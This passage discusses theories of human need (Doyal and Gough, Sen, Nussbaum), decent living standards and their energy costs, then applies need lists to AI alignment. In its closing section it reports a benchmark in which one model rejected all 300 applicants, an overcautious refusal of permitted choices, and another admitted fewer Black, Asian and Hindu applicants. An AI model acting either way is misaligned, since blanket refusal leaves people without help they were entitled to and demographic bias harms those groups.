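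### The eleven intermediate needs

Doyal and Gough group the universal satisfier characteristics under eleven headings, which they call intermediate needs:

1. nutritious food and clean water
2. protective housing
3. a non-hazardous work environment
4. a non-hazardous physical environment
5. safe birth control and child-bearing
6. appropriate health care
7. a secure childhood
8. significant primary relationships, such as those with family and close friends
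9. physical security
10. economic security
11. appropriate education

Roughly, the first six support physical health and the last five support autonomy. Critical autonomy also requires people to learn about other cultures, since they cannot compare their own rules with rules they have never heard of.

Gough admits that the headings are partly arbitrary. Using fewer would make each one vaguer, and using more would make the list harder to take in. But he and Doyal insist that extra provision under one heading cannot make up for a shortage under another. They allow a few exceptions, mostly physical. For example, people who live in the cold or do heavy work need more food, so a warmer house can reduce how much they need to eat.

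The only test for inclusion is whether something contributes positively to health and autonomy in every culture. It does not matter how many people want or have it. Sexual relationships fail this test because some people do well without them.

If one person who manages without something is enough to exclude it, a secure childhood and health care should also come off the list. Some people with violent parents grow up to be healthy and independent, and some healthy people never see a doctor. Gough words the test in two ways, asking in one place whether something *contributes* to health and autonomy everywhere and in another whether it is *necessary* everywhere. Strict necessity would leave little more than food, water and protection from the cold.

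Doyal and Gough's test for intermediate needs works better if it concerns risk. An item then belongs on their list if going without it makes people in every culture more likely to fall ill or lose autonomy. A secure childhood and health care probably meet this standard. But the fact that some celibate people are healthy would no longer be enough to exclude sexual relationships. Researchers would have to compare people who have them with similar people who do not. Doyal and Gough could reply that the list already includes significant primary relationships, which cover most of what people without sexual relationships would lack.

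### Experts and the people concerned

Doyal and Gough draw up the list from scientific and anthropological research and expect it to change as this knowledge grows. They also want to hear from the people whose needs are in question. For example, an engineer may know how much water a family needs, but the woman who fetches it knows that the new pump stands on land she is not allowed to cross. Following the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Doyal and Gough think the most rational solution is the one that wins the widest agreement in a fair debate, in which everyone has the best available technical knowledge, the skills to take part and an equal say. Few real debates meet these conditions, and in practice they suggest using focus groups.

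Gough finds some support for the list of intermediate needs in David Clark's 2003 survey of poor people in a South African township and a village. He says the list includes all the concerns that Clark accuses philosophers of neglecting, such as income, job opportunities, education, free time, sleep and personal safety. But the list does not name free time or sleep. Sleep would easily pass the test, so the survey gave Gough a reason to add it.

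When experts and the people concerned disagree, Doyal and Gough favour compromise, except about the general character of basic needs and rights. If village elders say that girls do not need an education, the two sides can negotiate the school's hours and language, but not whether the girls need an education.

Other conflicts are harder to resolve. Suppose doctors want all the women in a district to give birth in its hospital because it is safer. Many women prefer to stay at home because the hospital's staff insult them and nobody else can look after their older children. A kinder hospital with a nursery might satisfy everyone, but the district cannot afford one. Trusting the doctors about the risks and the women about how the hospital treats them would help. But someone still has to weigh a small extra risk of death against humiliation and neglected children, and Doyal and Gough give no rule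 for this. Gough admits that how to reconcile the two kinds of knowledge "remains to be tackled".

### The minimum optimorum

Doyal and Gough set their standard for basic needs at an optimum, not a bare minimum. They distinguish two levels, which Soper quotes. At the *participation optimum*, people have enough health and autonomy to choose which of their culture's activities to take part in. At the *critical optimum*, they also have critical autonomy.

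For each intermediate need, the standard is the *minimum optimorum*, or "minopt", which is the smallest amount that is enough for optimal health or autonomy. The invented figures below show how planners could find it for clean water, if people's other needs were already met:

| Litres per person per day | Healthy days per year | Gain from the last ten litres |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | – |
| 20 | 330 | 30 |
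| 30 | 345 | 15 |
| 40 | 352 | 7 |
| 50 | 355 | 3 |
| 60 | 355 | 0 |

The minopt, the smallest amount that gives the full health benefit, is 50 litres of water per person. People can survive on 10 litres, but they are ill much more often. Suppose one village has 60 litres per person and another of the same size has 40. If 10 litres per person are moved from the first village to the second, the first loses no healthy days and everyone in the second gains three.

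This method requires the gains to stop at some point. Gough calls the relationship "asymptotic", which strictly means that health gets ever closer to its maximum without reaching it. If each ten litres of water added half as many healthy days as the ten before, more water would always bring some gain, and planners would have to decide when the gain was too small to matter. That decision is easy enough for water but much harder for health care, where expensive new treatments keep adding small gains, and for education, because there is no unit for measuring autonomy and one more year of study might always help someone to choose better.

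### Sweden, Costa Rica and Sri Lanka

Planners also have to know how much health and autonomy is optimal. Doyal and Gough use the most recent standards achieved by whichever social group meets its members' basic needs best overall, rather than deriving a standard from first principles. In the late 1980s they judged that group to be Sweden. For poorer countries they add a "constrained optimum", the best that any country at a similar level of development has achieved. They chose Costa Rica as the model for middle-income countries and Sri Lanka for poor ones.

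Comparing a poor country with Sweden shows how much its people lack, while comparing it with Sri Lanka suggests how much its government could achieve with the money it has. But Gough concedes that a standard based on the best-performing countries is hardly the independent one he and Doyal set out to find. It also cannot reveal a harm that every country suffers, such as lead exposure if all of them burned leaded petrol.

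Paul Wetherly objected in 1996 that a standard of this kind is relative to its time, and therefore to particular societies and cultures. Gough accepts the first point but denies that the second follows. Knowledge about needs improves, but at any given time the best knowledge applies to everyone, so the theory is "relative in time but absolute in space". This is a good reply with regard to knowledge, since a vitamin discovered in one country is just as necessary in others. But it does not fit the constrained optimum, which sets different standards for Sweden and Sri Lanka in the same year. Gough would do better to say that the constrained optimum measures what governments can reasonably achieve rather than what people need.

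Soper thought the Swedish standard might be too high, because the rest of the world and future generations could not all use energy as extravagantly as Sweden did. Gough replied that the constrained optimum allows for this. If the planet cannot support optimal health and autonomy for everyone, people will have to settle for less, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. He recognised that this shifts the theory from what people require to what everyone could have.

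The shift seems unnecessary. The principle that "ought" implies "can" limits people's duties, not their needs. If the world could not grow enough food for everyone, hungry people would still need to eat, even if nobody were to blame for their hunger. It would be better to keep the standard and record how far the world falls short of it.

### Why some countries meet needs better than others

In *Why do levels of human welfare vary among nations?*, Gough and Thomas (1994) used Doyal and Gough's theory to build a set of indicators and map how well countries met their people's needs. They criticised earlier researchers for relying on a single index, usually the Physical Quality of Life Index. They tested seven explanations for the differences between countries using path analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much each factor affects an outcome directly and how much it does so through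 other factors.

Income per head was only one of several influences on how well countries met needs. Economic and political independence, greater democracy and respect for human rights, capable and willing governments, and greater equality between men and women each had a positive effect of their own.

Costa Rica and Sri Lanka fit the finding about income, since both did well for their level of development. The other results are less certain, because path analysis depends on the researchers' assumptions about what causes what. Democracy may lead governments to provide schools and clinics, but healthy and educated people may also be better at winning democracy.

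### Decent living standards

Soper's worry about energy has become more pressing as the climate has warmed. In a 2014 paper, Gough argues that climate change threatens well-being worldwide and far into the future, so we need a concept of well-being that applies to everyone it threatens, and that only need provides one. Preferences are unsuitable because we cannot ask people born in 2100 what they want or watch what they buy. We can still be fairly sure that they will need clean water and homes that are not dangerously hot.

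To find out how much energy such needs require, someone has to put numbers on them. In 2018, Narasimha Rao and Jihoon Min proposed *decent living standards*, a set of minimum goods and services for everyone. Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues, in *Water, land, materials, and emissions for providing decent living standards*, use the following thresholds, some of which vary between countries:

| Service | Minimum per person | Closest intermediate need |
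|---|---|---|
| Housing | 15 square metres | Protective housing |
| Food | 1,907–2,327 kilocalories a day | Food and clean water |
| Water | 50 litres a day | Food and clean water |
| Health care | 1.6 square metres of buildings | Health care |
| Education | 1.2–4.2 square metres of buildings | Education |
| Clothing | 2.4–4.8 kilograms a year | None |
| Transport | 3,549–15,000 kilometres a year | None |
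| Communication | A phone, a laptop and internet access | None |

The table has no row for a secure childhood or close relationships, which take few materials to provide. It also measures education by floor space, so a school without a teacher would count. Floor space is reasonable for estimating the environmental impact of buildings, but not for finding out whether children are learning. The thresholds also aren't minopts, because a family might well be healthier with more than 15 square metres per person.

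Far more people fall below these standards than below the usual poverty lines. Streeck, Veléz-Henao and colleagues, in *Small increases in material stocks to achieve decent living standards globally*, cite estimates that 64 per cent of the world's people lack decent transport, 48 per cent sanitation, 36 per cent a decent water supply and 30 per cent decent housing. Only about 9 per cent were living on less than $1.90 a day.

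### What decent living would cost the planet

Early estimates were encouraging. In *Providing Decent Living with Minimum Energy* (2020), Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues calculated that the world could provide decent living for everyone in 2050 with no more energy than it used in 1960, despite a much larger population. But this would require advanced technology everywhere, and richer people would have to cut their consumption to a sufficient level.

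Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag (2025), in *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?*, allow for the fact that people do not share energy equally. Their global averages, per person per year, are:

| | Energy (gigajoules) | Materials (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for decent living | 22 | 4.6 |
| Average use needed to bring the poorest tenth up to the minimum, with present inequality within countries | 43 | 8.4 |
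| Actual use (2015 for energy, 2019 for materials) | 55 | 12 |

Twenty-two gigajoules a year would run a 700-watt appliance day and night. The figure includes the energy that factories and farms use to supply each person.

Inequality raises the requirement because average use has to be well above the minimum if the poorest are to reach it. The size of the increase depends on the Gini coefficient, *G*, which is 0 if everyone uses the same amount and 1 if one person uses everything. The multipliers that Millward-Hopkins and colleagues report fit the formula:

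average use needed = minimum × (1 + *G*) / (1 − *G*)

In India, the minimum is 20.5 gigajoules and *G* is 0.3, so the average Indian would have to use about 38 gigajoules, but actually uses 17. Even perfectly equal sharing would leave everyone below the minimum, so India needs to use more energy whatever it does about inequality. At its present rate of growth, average use will not reach 38 gigajoules until after 2050. By contrast, 14 of the 59 countries that are short of energy could end the shortage just by becoming as equal as Norway or Slovenia.

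These figures partly answer Soper. The world already uses more than enough energy to give everyone a decent minimum, but the distribution is uneven. Half of all countries have too little, and energy use is growing about four times as fast in countries that have more than they need. However, decent living is a minimum, while Doyal and Gough want an optimum, and the estimates do not show that people living on 22 gigajoules a year would be as healthy as Swedes.

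Poor countries also need more buildings, roads and machines. Streeck and colleagues estimate that a decent life requires about 38 tonnes of these per person, and that people in sub-Saharan Africa are on average 22 tonnes short. Making up the shortages everywhere would add about 12 per cent to what the world has already built. At recent rates of construction, this could be done by 2030, but only if builders worked on nothing else. If they keep building for richer people as they have in the past, total new construction could be ten times as large.

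The effect on the climate depends heavily on how countries provide these things. Vélez-Henao and colleagues estimate that bringing everyone up to the minimum with 2015 technology would produce greenhouse gases equivalent to 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 22 per cent of that year's emissions. With low-carbon electricity, half as much meat, and a quarter of private travel switched to active travel such as cycling, it would produce 3 billion tonnes, or about 6 per cent. (The article says 1 per cent, which seems to be a slip.) A decent life takes 16 tonnes of materials a year in South Africa and only 3 in Ethiopia, largely because South Africa burns so much coal for electricity while Ethiopia relies on hydropower.

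Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues (2026), in *Future Energy and Material Scenarios Based on Decent Living Standards*, reviewed 96 studies and concluded that meeting everyone's minimum does, and will continue to do, less damage than consumption above it. They found the most disagreement about transport, which is not surprising because how far people need to travel depends on where the schools, shops and clinics are. The lowest threshold in the table is 3,549 kilometres a year, for Hong Kong, and the highest is more than four times that. A spread-out city could reduce the energy its residents need, without reducing their health care, by opening more local clinics.

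## Needs compared with capabilities

Decent living standards allow 15 square metres of housing per person, but a wheelchair user needs more room to turn round than someone who walks. Amartya Sen thinks economists are wrong to judge how well off people are by what they own, because people differ in what they can do with the same things. His *capability approach* has largely displaced basic needs as a guide to development policy. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has used similar ideas to list ten capabilities that she thinks every government should guarantee.

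### What people can do with what they have

Sen set out the main ideas in *Standard of Living*, a pair of lectures he gave in 1985. A *functioning* is something a person manages to be or do, such as being well nourished or visiting friends. A *capability* is the real freedom to achieve a functioning. A person's overall capability is the set of combinations of functionings open to them. Combinations matter because someone may be able to afford either a warm flat or evening classes, but not both. Sen does not judge this set only by the number of options, since a choice of three polluted wells is worth less than one clean tap.

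Suppose two women in the same town do the same job and each have £1,500 a month, but one of them uses a wheelchair. The figures are invented:

| Monthly spending | Woman who walks | Wheelchair user |
|---|---|---|
| Rent (the wheelchair user needs a flat without steps) | £600 | £700 |
| Travel (the buses have no ramps, so she takes taxis) | £60 | £240 |
| Wheelchair repairs and help at home | £0 | £160 |
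| Food, heating and other bills | £340 | £400 |
| Left over | £500 | £0 |

Only the woman who walks can afford to go away for a weekend or take a course. The wheelchair user would need £2,000 a month to have as much left over. If the town fitted ramps to its buses, her travel would cost £60 and she would have £180 left without earning any more. Her difficulty turning money into functionings therefore comes partly from her body and partly from buses without ramps.

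People also need different amounts of food to be well nourished. In Sen's example, one poor man eats more than another but is more undernourished because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Pregnancy, hard physical work and a cold climate increase how much people have to eat.

Social customs affect what people can do with their money too. In 1984, the British minister Rhodes Boyson mocked the idea of relative poverty by pointing out that Americans on the poverty line earned more than fifty times the average Indian income. Sen replied that some capabilities, such as entertaining friends or appearing in public without shame, cost more in a country where most people have cars, televisions and good clothes. The minimum can be the same everywhere even though the income needed to reach it varies. Doyal and Gough make the same point when they say that needs are universal but satisfiers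 vary.

### Fasting and starving

Sen compares two equally undernourished people, one too poor to buy food and the other fasting for religious reasons. Their nutritional functioning is the same, but only the person who is fasting has the capability to be well nourished.

Sen thinks such freedom can matter even to people who would not use it. Suppose a woman has always wanted to be a nurse and becomes one, and the government then bars women from every other profession. Her daily life is the same as before, but she has arguably lost something. Sen suggests we could include this loss when we describe what she does, since being a nurse when one could have been an engineer is different from being a nurse when no other profession is allowed. He still thinks the life a person actually leads should count for most when we assess their standard of living.

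If needs are what people require to avoid harm, then both people in Sen's example, the one who is fasting and the one who is starving, need food. A doctor would be right to say this of the person who is fasting. But a relief agency with one food parcel also has to know which of them could eat without its help, and a theory that records only unmet needs would leave this out.

What people achieve is much easier to observe than what they could have achieved. To compare China with India in the early 1980s, Sen uses life expectancy (67 years against 55) and literacy (more than two-thirds against about a third). Morris's Physical Quality of Life Index combined similar figures into a score. Sen instead sets his beside China's famine of 1959–61 and its restrictions on news, leaving readers to see that China did better in some ways and worse in others.

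### Sen's criticisms of basic needs

Sen thought the basic needs planners were moving in the right direction but had not explained why needs matter. If needs matter because meeting them makes people happy, happiness is the real goal. If they matter because of the lives people can lead, he thought planners should define them as functionings and capabilities. He also complained that the planners focused on goods, aimed only for a minimum and treated people as passive. Reader (2006), in *Does a Basic Needs Approach Require Capabilities?*, argues that a needs approach can meet all the capability theorists' criticisms, and that these theorists displaced it too quickly.

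The complaint that the basic needs approach focused on goods is fair to much of what agencies did. The ILO's list consisted largely of things such as food, furniture and public transport. But the leading theorists had more in mind. *Critique of Alternatives* (Crocker 2008) reports that Paul Streeten replied to Sen by asking whether basic needs were the conditions for a full, long and healthy life or the goods that were supposed to provide them. Streeten admitted that very little was known about how goods produced such a life. Frances Stewart, another leading theorist, later called the approach's aim "virtually identical" to improving what people can be or do. According to Sabina Alkire, who works on the capability approach, the World Bank and the ILO started programmes before researchers had settled such questions, and concentrated on goods because these were cheap and easy to measure.

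The complaint about goods does not apply to Doyal and Gough, because the basic needs in their theory are health and autonomy. Gough says their idea of need is comparable to functionings and capabilities. However, anyone who turns needs into quantities per person can repeat the planners' mistake. Fifteen square metres of housing or 50 litres of water may be a sensible average for estimating the world's energy use, but a bad test of whether a particular disabled person has enough.

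Sen feared that concentrating on minimum requirements would weaken opposition to inequality. This focus can also lead an agency that wants to report good figures to help people just below the minimum instead of those furthest below it. Suppose the minimum is 2,000 kilocalories a day, five people get 1,900 and another five get 1,200. An agency has 500 kilocalories a day to give away. If it gives 100 to each person on 1,900, the number of people below the minimum falls from ten to five. If it gives 100 to each person on 1,200, the number stays at ten.

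This is a good objection to counting people below a line, but it applies to capability theorists as well. Crocker points out that Sen himself defines basic capabilities as the ability to achieve crucial functionings "up to certain levels". Either side can avoid the problem by recording how far each person falls short. Theorists of need also don't have to set the line low, and Doyal and Gough aim for an optimum. Fardell (2020) argues in *Conceptualising Capabilities and Dimensions of Advantage as Needs* that Streeten and Stewart used "basic" to mean essential to a full human life, not just enough for survival.

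Part of Sen's complaint still holds, because a theory of need does not settle how to divide what is left once everyone has enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in reply that meeting everyone's needs may first require a good deal of redistribution, and that people need more to live decently in a richer society. But if everyone in a country had enough and a few families owned nearly everything else, a critic of that inequality would have to appeal to something other than need.

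Sen also argued that talk of needs presents people as passive, waiting for others to supply what they lack, whereas talk of capabilities directs attention to what they can do for themselves. Fardell answers that people need to do things as well as have them, and that others generally cannot do these things for them. A child who needs to learn to read, for example, has to do the reading. Streeten had written in 1979 that the aim was to provide *opportunities* for people's full development. But the planners of the 1970s deserved the criticism, because few had worked out how the public would take part.

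Governments can also offer people what they need without forcing it on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against valuing choice for its own sake. If a village with a polluted well gets clean water, there is no reason to keep the old well open just to give the villagers a choice.

Doyal and Gough recognise people's agency by making autonomy a basic need. But Alkire, as Fardell describes her objection, argues that some needs theorists list autonomy beside needs such as food and health, when freedom ought to be part of how people achieve each of them. Suppose a woman in a care home is well fed, votes, and sees whomever she likes, but has no say over what or when she eats. Someone who assesses her nutrition and her general autonomy separately may miss this lack of choice, but someone who asks whether she has the capability to feed herself well will notice it.

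This objection applies to Doyal and Gough as much as to the planners, and Gough largely accepts it. He says that their theory underplays the distinction between functionings and capabilities, and that adopting the distinction would help them answer the remaining charges of paternalism. He is right, because a government could then guarantee that everyone is able to eat well without objecting when someone fasts.

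Capability theorists can in turn borrow from theories of need. People lack many capabilities that do not matter, such as the ability to buy a sports car, whereas a need always gives others some reason to help. *Critiquing capabilities* (2009) goes further and argues that the concept of capability distracts people from struggling to claim what they need. That seems too harsh, since Sen separates basic capabilities from trivial ones. But to do so he has to ask what people cannot do without, as theorists of need already did.

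### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Nussbaum gives her list in *Women and Human Development* (2000). In outline, and using the wording that Gough reproduces, people should be able to have:

1. **Life:** to live a life of normal length
2. **Bodily health:** to be healthy, well nourished and adequately housed
3. **Bodily integrity:** to move about freely, be safe from assault, and have opportunities for sexual satisfaction and choice about reproduction
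4. **Senses, imagination and thought:** to use their minds with the help of a good education, express themselves freely, enjoy pleasant experiences and avoid unnecessary pain
5. **Emotions:** to love, grieve and feel justified anger, without fear or abuse having stunted their emotional development
6. **Practical reason:** to form an idea of the good and think critically about how to live
7. **Affiliation:** to live with others and care about them, and to have others treat them as equals
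8. **Other species:** to live with concern for animals, plants and nature
9. **Play:** to laugh and enjoy recreation
10. **Control over their environment:** to take part in politics, and to own property and seek work on equal terms with others

Martha Nussbaum started from Aristotle's ethics and looked for areas of life in which almost every person has to make choices, such as how to face danger. She took from this the idea of a dignified, free being who shapes a life together with other people. A capability belongs on her list if everyone needs it to live a life worthy of that dignity.

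Since the 1990s, Nussbaum has followed the political philosopher John Rawls in presenting her list of capabilities as political principles that people with different religions and philosophies could all accept for their own reasons. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. She revised the list after discussions with academics and with women's groups, notably in India. Each society can fill in the details. Literacy, for example, is the modern form of a more general capability. Nussbaum argues that governments should guarantee adults each capability and let them decide whether to use it.

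Fardell argues that these capabilities are effectively needs. If a person who lacks any one of them cannot live a fully human life, then each is necessary for such a life. Nussbaum nearly says so herself when she writes that more of one capability cannot satisfy "the need for" another.

### The two lists side by side

Gough compares her list with his and Doyal's line by line:

| Doyal and Gough | Closest match in Nussbaum |
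|---|---|
| *Universal goals* | |
| Avoiding serious harm | Bodily integrity |
| Social participation | Affiliation (living with others) |
| Critical participation | Control over environment (political) |
| *Basic needs* | |
| Staying alive | Life |
| Physical health | Bodily health |
| Mental capacity (intellectual and emotional) | Senses, imagination and thought; emotions; affiliation (self-respect) |
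| Cultural understanding | Senses, imagination and thought |
| Opportunities to participate | Affiliation |
| Critical autonomy | Practical reason; senses, imagination and thought |
| *Intermediate needs* | |
| Food and water | Bodily health |
| Housing | Bodily health |
| Non-hazardous environment | No match |
| Safe birth control and child-bearing | Bodily health; bodily integrity |
| Health care | No match |
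| Secure childhood | Bodily integrity; emotions |
| Primary relationships | Emotions |
| Physical security | Bodily integrity |
| Economic security | Control over environment (material) |
| Education | Senses, imagination and thought |
| *What society must provide* | |
| Civil and political rights | Affiliation (no discrimination); control over environment (political) |
| Social and economic rights | Control over environment (material) |
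| *No match* | Some of affiliation; other species; play |

The overlap is large, which is striking because neither side knew of the other's work. Some matches are loose, however. For instance, Gough pairs practical reason with critical autonomy, but says in a note that the ability to reflect on one's own desires is part of autonomy of agency everywhere. Much of practical reason therefore belongs under autonomy of agency.

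Only Doyal and Gough list health care and a non-hazardous environment, but these are means to health, which Nussbaum also values. Gough thinks that naming the means brings his list closer to the problems of poor people. David Clark, who surveyed poor South Africans, similarly thought that Nussbaum neglected poor people's everyday concerns. His criticism is fair on working conditions, which she describes in terms of reason and mutual recognition rather than dangerous machines. But her list does cover education, safety from assault and the right to seek work.

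Nussbaum values play and living with other species for their own sake. Gough finds it "incredible" that living with concern for nature should rank equally with bodily integrity, especially as Nussbaum admits there is no consensus on it. He can count pollution that makes people ill as damage to their health, but he has no way to count the loss to a healthy person who has no contact with nature.

The table also doesn't show that Doyal and Gough disagree with Nussbaum about sex. Doyal and Gough leave out sexual relationships because some people live well without them. Nussbaum includes *opportunities* for sexual satisfaction. Some people are content to be celibate, but that is no more an objection to including these opportunities than fasting is to guaranteeing everyone food.

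### Which derivation is firmer

Gough claims that his and Doyal's derivation is more economical and logical than Nussbaum's, and he has three objections to hers. First, if she can justify her list of capabilities by argument, it is unclear what she learns by asking people what they want, especially when their wants have adapted to their circumstances. Second, a list that is open to revision might never stop growing. The legal theorist Roberto Gargarella pointed out that the United States and India cannot represent the whole world, and there are some 200 other countries to consult. Third, Nussbaum has not systematically tested the list against the values of poor people.

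Nussbaum answers the first objection by giving more weight to what people want when they are educated, secure, free from intimidation and respected as equals. She also claims that women who have gained new capabilities do not want to lose them, and that although some go back to wearing the veil, they rarely want to force every woman to wear it. This may well be true, but education, security and equal respect are already on her list of capabilities. She may therefore find support for the list partly because she has chosen to listen to people who live by it.

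Gough's claim is convincing for the intermediate needs. If someone proposes adding clean air to that list, researchers can find out whether people who breathe dirty air fall ill. Nussbaum has no comparable test for whether concern for other species belongs on her list of capabilities. But research can establish only what supports health and autonomy, not that nothing else matters. The argument that nothing else matters depends on a definition of serious harm that Doyal and Gough do not always state in the same way.

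Play illustrates the difference. Doyal and Gough can add play to what a secure childhood requires only if children who never play grow up less confident and less able to make decisions. Someone could accept evidence that these children turn out healthy and capable and still think that a childhood without play is a bad one. Nussbaum can agree, but she can offer those who disagree only an intuition about human dignity.

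### Why Sen refuses to fix a list

Sen is willing to name important capabilities, and often mentions avoiding starvation and early death, being able to read, and being free to speak and take part in politics. But he rejects a single permanent list that theorists have drawn up without public discussion. In a passage that Crocker quotes, he says such a list would "deny the possibility of fruitful public participation". Sen and Alkire also think the right list depends on its purpose. For example, an official trying to detect a famine should look at different things from one comparing school systems.

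Sen is also reluctant to fix how much each capability counts. If one life is better than another in some respect and worse in none, it is better overall, whatever the weights. Where one person is healthier and another better educated, Sen would settle for a rough range of weights and accept that some comparisons have no answer.

Nussbaum worries that a community, even a democratic one, may leave some of its members without capabilities they ought to have. For example, if men dominate a district's public meetings and decide that girls' education is unimportant, that decision will leave the district's women less able to challenge it twenty years later. Nussbaum therefore wants her list of capabilities in every country's constitution.

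If a majority votes against protecting a basic capability, Sen can say that the discussion before the vote was not fair. But a fair discussion requires people who have enough to eat, can understand the issues and are free to speak, so he has reason to protect at least those capabilities from a majority vote. He would then have a short list of the capabilities that public discussion requires, rather like Doyal and Gough's list, and would leave everything else open.

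### People who cannot choose for themselves

Young children cannot make some decisions for themselves, such as whether to have a vaccination. Nussbaum makes capability the goal for adults, but accepts that governments may have to compel children to do some things, such as attend school, so that they have more capabilities later. Doyal and Gough can reach the same conclusion from the needs for health care, education and a secure childhood.

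These justifications depend on the adult the child will become, so they do not apply to a child who will die young. Nussbaum's list has an advantage here because it includes pain and loving attachments, which matter to a dying child now. Yet she describes even these as things people should be *able* to have, while small children mostly need the functionings themselves. A baby in pain, for example, needs the pain to stop.

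Advanced dementia is harder, because there is usually no prospect of recovering the ability to choose. A woman who fasted every year for her religion might, once she has advanced dementia, push her lunch away. She is not fasting, since she no longer knows what a fast is, but she does not lack food either. Someone who looked only at her options would conclude that she was free to eat. Nussbaum can avoid this mistake because she distinguishes *internal* capabilities, which depend on a person's own condition, from *combined* capabilities, which also require suitable circumstances. The woman has the circumstances but may lack the internal capability.

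Asking what she needs is more useful. She may have toothache, be unable to swallow properly, or no longer recognise the food, and each problem calls for different help. She needs nourishment whether or not she wants it, but that does not mean the staff should force her to eat, which would frighten her and might hurt her. She may still be able to choose between soup and yoghurt if someone shows her both.

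Neither list as a whole fits her well. Doyal and Gough count her loss of autonomy as a serious harm, and Nussbaum holds that people below the threshold for practical reason cannot live in a fully human way. Davies objects to theories that make autonomy essential, arguing that people without it can still have good lives. This objection therefore applies to both accounts. Fardell suggests avoiding the problem by treating a public list as a record of what people generally need, without insisting that each person needs every item. The woman may need comfort, familiar voices and freedom from pain, but not a vote.

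Someone else then has to decide which items apply to her, and she cannot correct that person's mistakes. She also could not take part in the public discussion Sen calls for. Her daughter may ask the home to follow the diet her religion requires, while the staff notice how much she enjoys the bacon she takes from other people's plates.

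## Using a list of needs to guide AI systems

People who design AI systems, like the staff of a care home, must decide what is good for others, who may be unable to correct their mistakes. Designers must also make many of these decisions before they know who the users will be.

Companies now offer *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. If a woman asks an agent to organise her week, overtime, exercise and dinner with friends would all fit her request. Designers who want a *beneficent AI*, one that does people good as well as following instructions and avoiding harm, therefore need some account of what is good for her, which they would not need for an assistant that only translates letters.

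### What preferences leave out

*Alignment* is the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions. The most common methods rely on preferences. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the system to give answers like the ones people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise this approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They object to treating people as if they approximately maximise their preferences, and to defining alignment as satisfying one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

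Researchers often infer preferences with a formula in which the probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to exp(*β* × *U*(*c*)), where *U* is how much the person values the option and *β* is how reliably they choose what they value. Suppose a user picks a flattering answer over a candid one three times out of four. The odds are 3 to 1, so *β* times the difference in value is ln 3, or about 1.1, in favour of flattery. But reversing the signs of both *β* and *U* leaves the product unchanged, so the same choices could equally come from someone who values candour but usually chooses against it. Researchers usually rule out this second interpretation by assuming that people choose roughly what they value. That assumption is more plausible when people choose ice cream than when they choose between flattery and candour.

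Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, that preferences change, and that people may be unable to put all their values on one scale. They propose instead that each system meet standards suited to its role, such as the role of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. Needs could be among the reasons people give in that negotiation, but the criticism of preferences does not show that a list of needs should replace them.

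In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied how researchers use the word "values". They started with four influential papers, collected 576 later ones that cited them, and kept 94 that focused on aligning AI with values. Of these, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91 per cent did not specify whose values.

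These figures are uncertain. All four starting papers helped to establish training on human preferences, so papers that cite them are likely to use preferences too. Two people read each paper, and they agreed on whether it defined values only 75 per cent of the time. If each had randomly judged 79 per cent of the papers not to define values, they would still have agreed about 67 per cent of the time. The review is good evidence that much of this research leaves values undefined, but the share may not be exactly four in five.

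### Lists already in use

Some developers and researchers already use theories of need. The Chinese platform Meituan sells services such as food delivery, haircuts and cinema tickets. *Open-Set Living Need Prediction with Large Language Models* (Lan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for predicting what Meituan's users need at a particular time and place. A language model predicts the need from past purchases by the user and by similar people, then rewrites the prediction to fit a framework based on Maslow's five levels.

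To make the framework, the researchers gave a language model a list of Meituan's services and asked which needs those services could meet. The framework lists dining venues, entertainment, parent-child activities and family celebrations under belonging, and art, exhibitions, travel and outdoor activities under self-actualization. It doesn't include calling an old friend, which can also meet a need for belonging but costs nothing.

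Lan and colleagues tested the system on past records from Beijing and Shanghai by checking whether the service a person had bought was among its top 20 suggestions:

| | Beijing | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| Without the Maslow step | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| Best competing method | 13.3% | 12.3% |

The Maslow step helped a little, but the researchers did not compare it with another framework, so any organized list of Meituan's services might have worked as well. A purchase also shows at most that someone wanted something. In one example, the system predicts "esteem needs" and a wish for more confidence because a user recently visited a hairdresser, a nail salon, a gym, a yoga studio and an eyelash salon. The user may simply enjoy yoga and be preparing for a wedding. Lan and colleagues warn that others could use such predictions to manipulate people.

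*PAPERSPLEASE* (Myung, Park and colleagues, 2025) tests which needs language models put first. Six models played an immigration inspector who may admit a few people without the right documents. The applicants' stories represent Alderfer's three needs. One applicant is fleeing famine (existence), another is looking for a lost mentor (relatedness), and a third wants to present software at a conference (growth).

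When the models judged 300 applicants one at a time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected them all. Four of the other five admitted fewer people for relatedness than for either existence or growth. When the models had to choose one of three applicants, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-14B mostly chose existence, while the other three spread their choices more evenly. Adding a line about each applicant's gender, race or religion made Llama 4 Maverick less likely to admit most groups, especially Black, Asian and Hindu applicants, although their stories had not changed.

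Because existence is the lowest level in Alderfer's theory, Myung and colleagues describe models that put it first as closer to human expectations. But the theory is about what people want for themselves, not whom they should help, so a starving applicant may deserve priority even if Alderfer was wrong about motivation.

Two other benchmarks cover flourishing more broadly. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some questions have correct answers, including anatomy questions that count towards health. Others ask for advice, which is marked by language models playing experts. These models can also mark the advice on other dimensions they consider relevant, so advice about retirement savings may earn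 a score for relationships.

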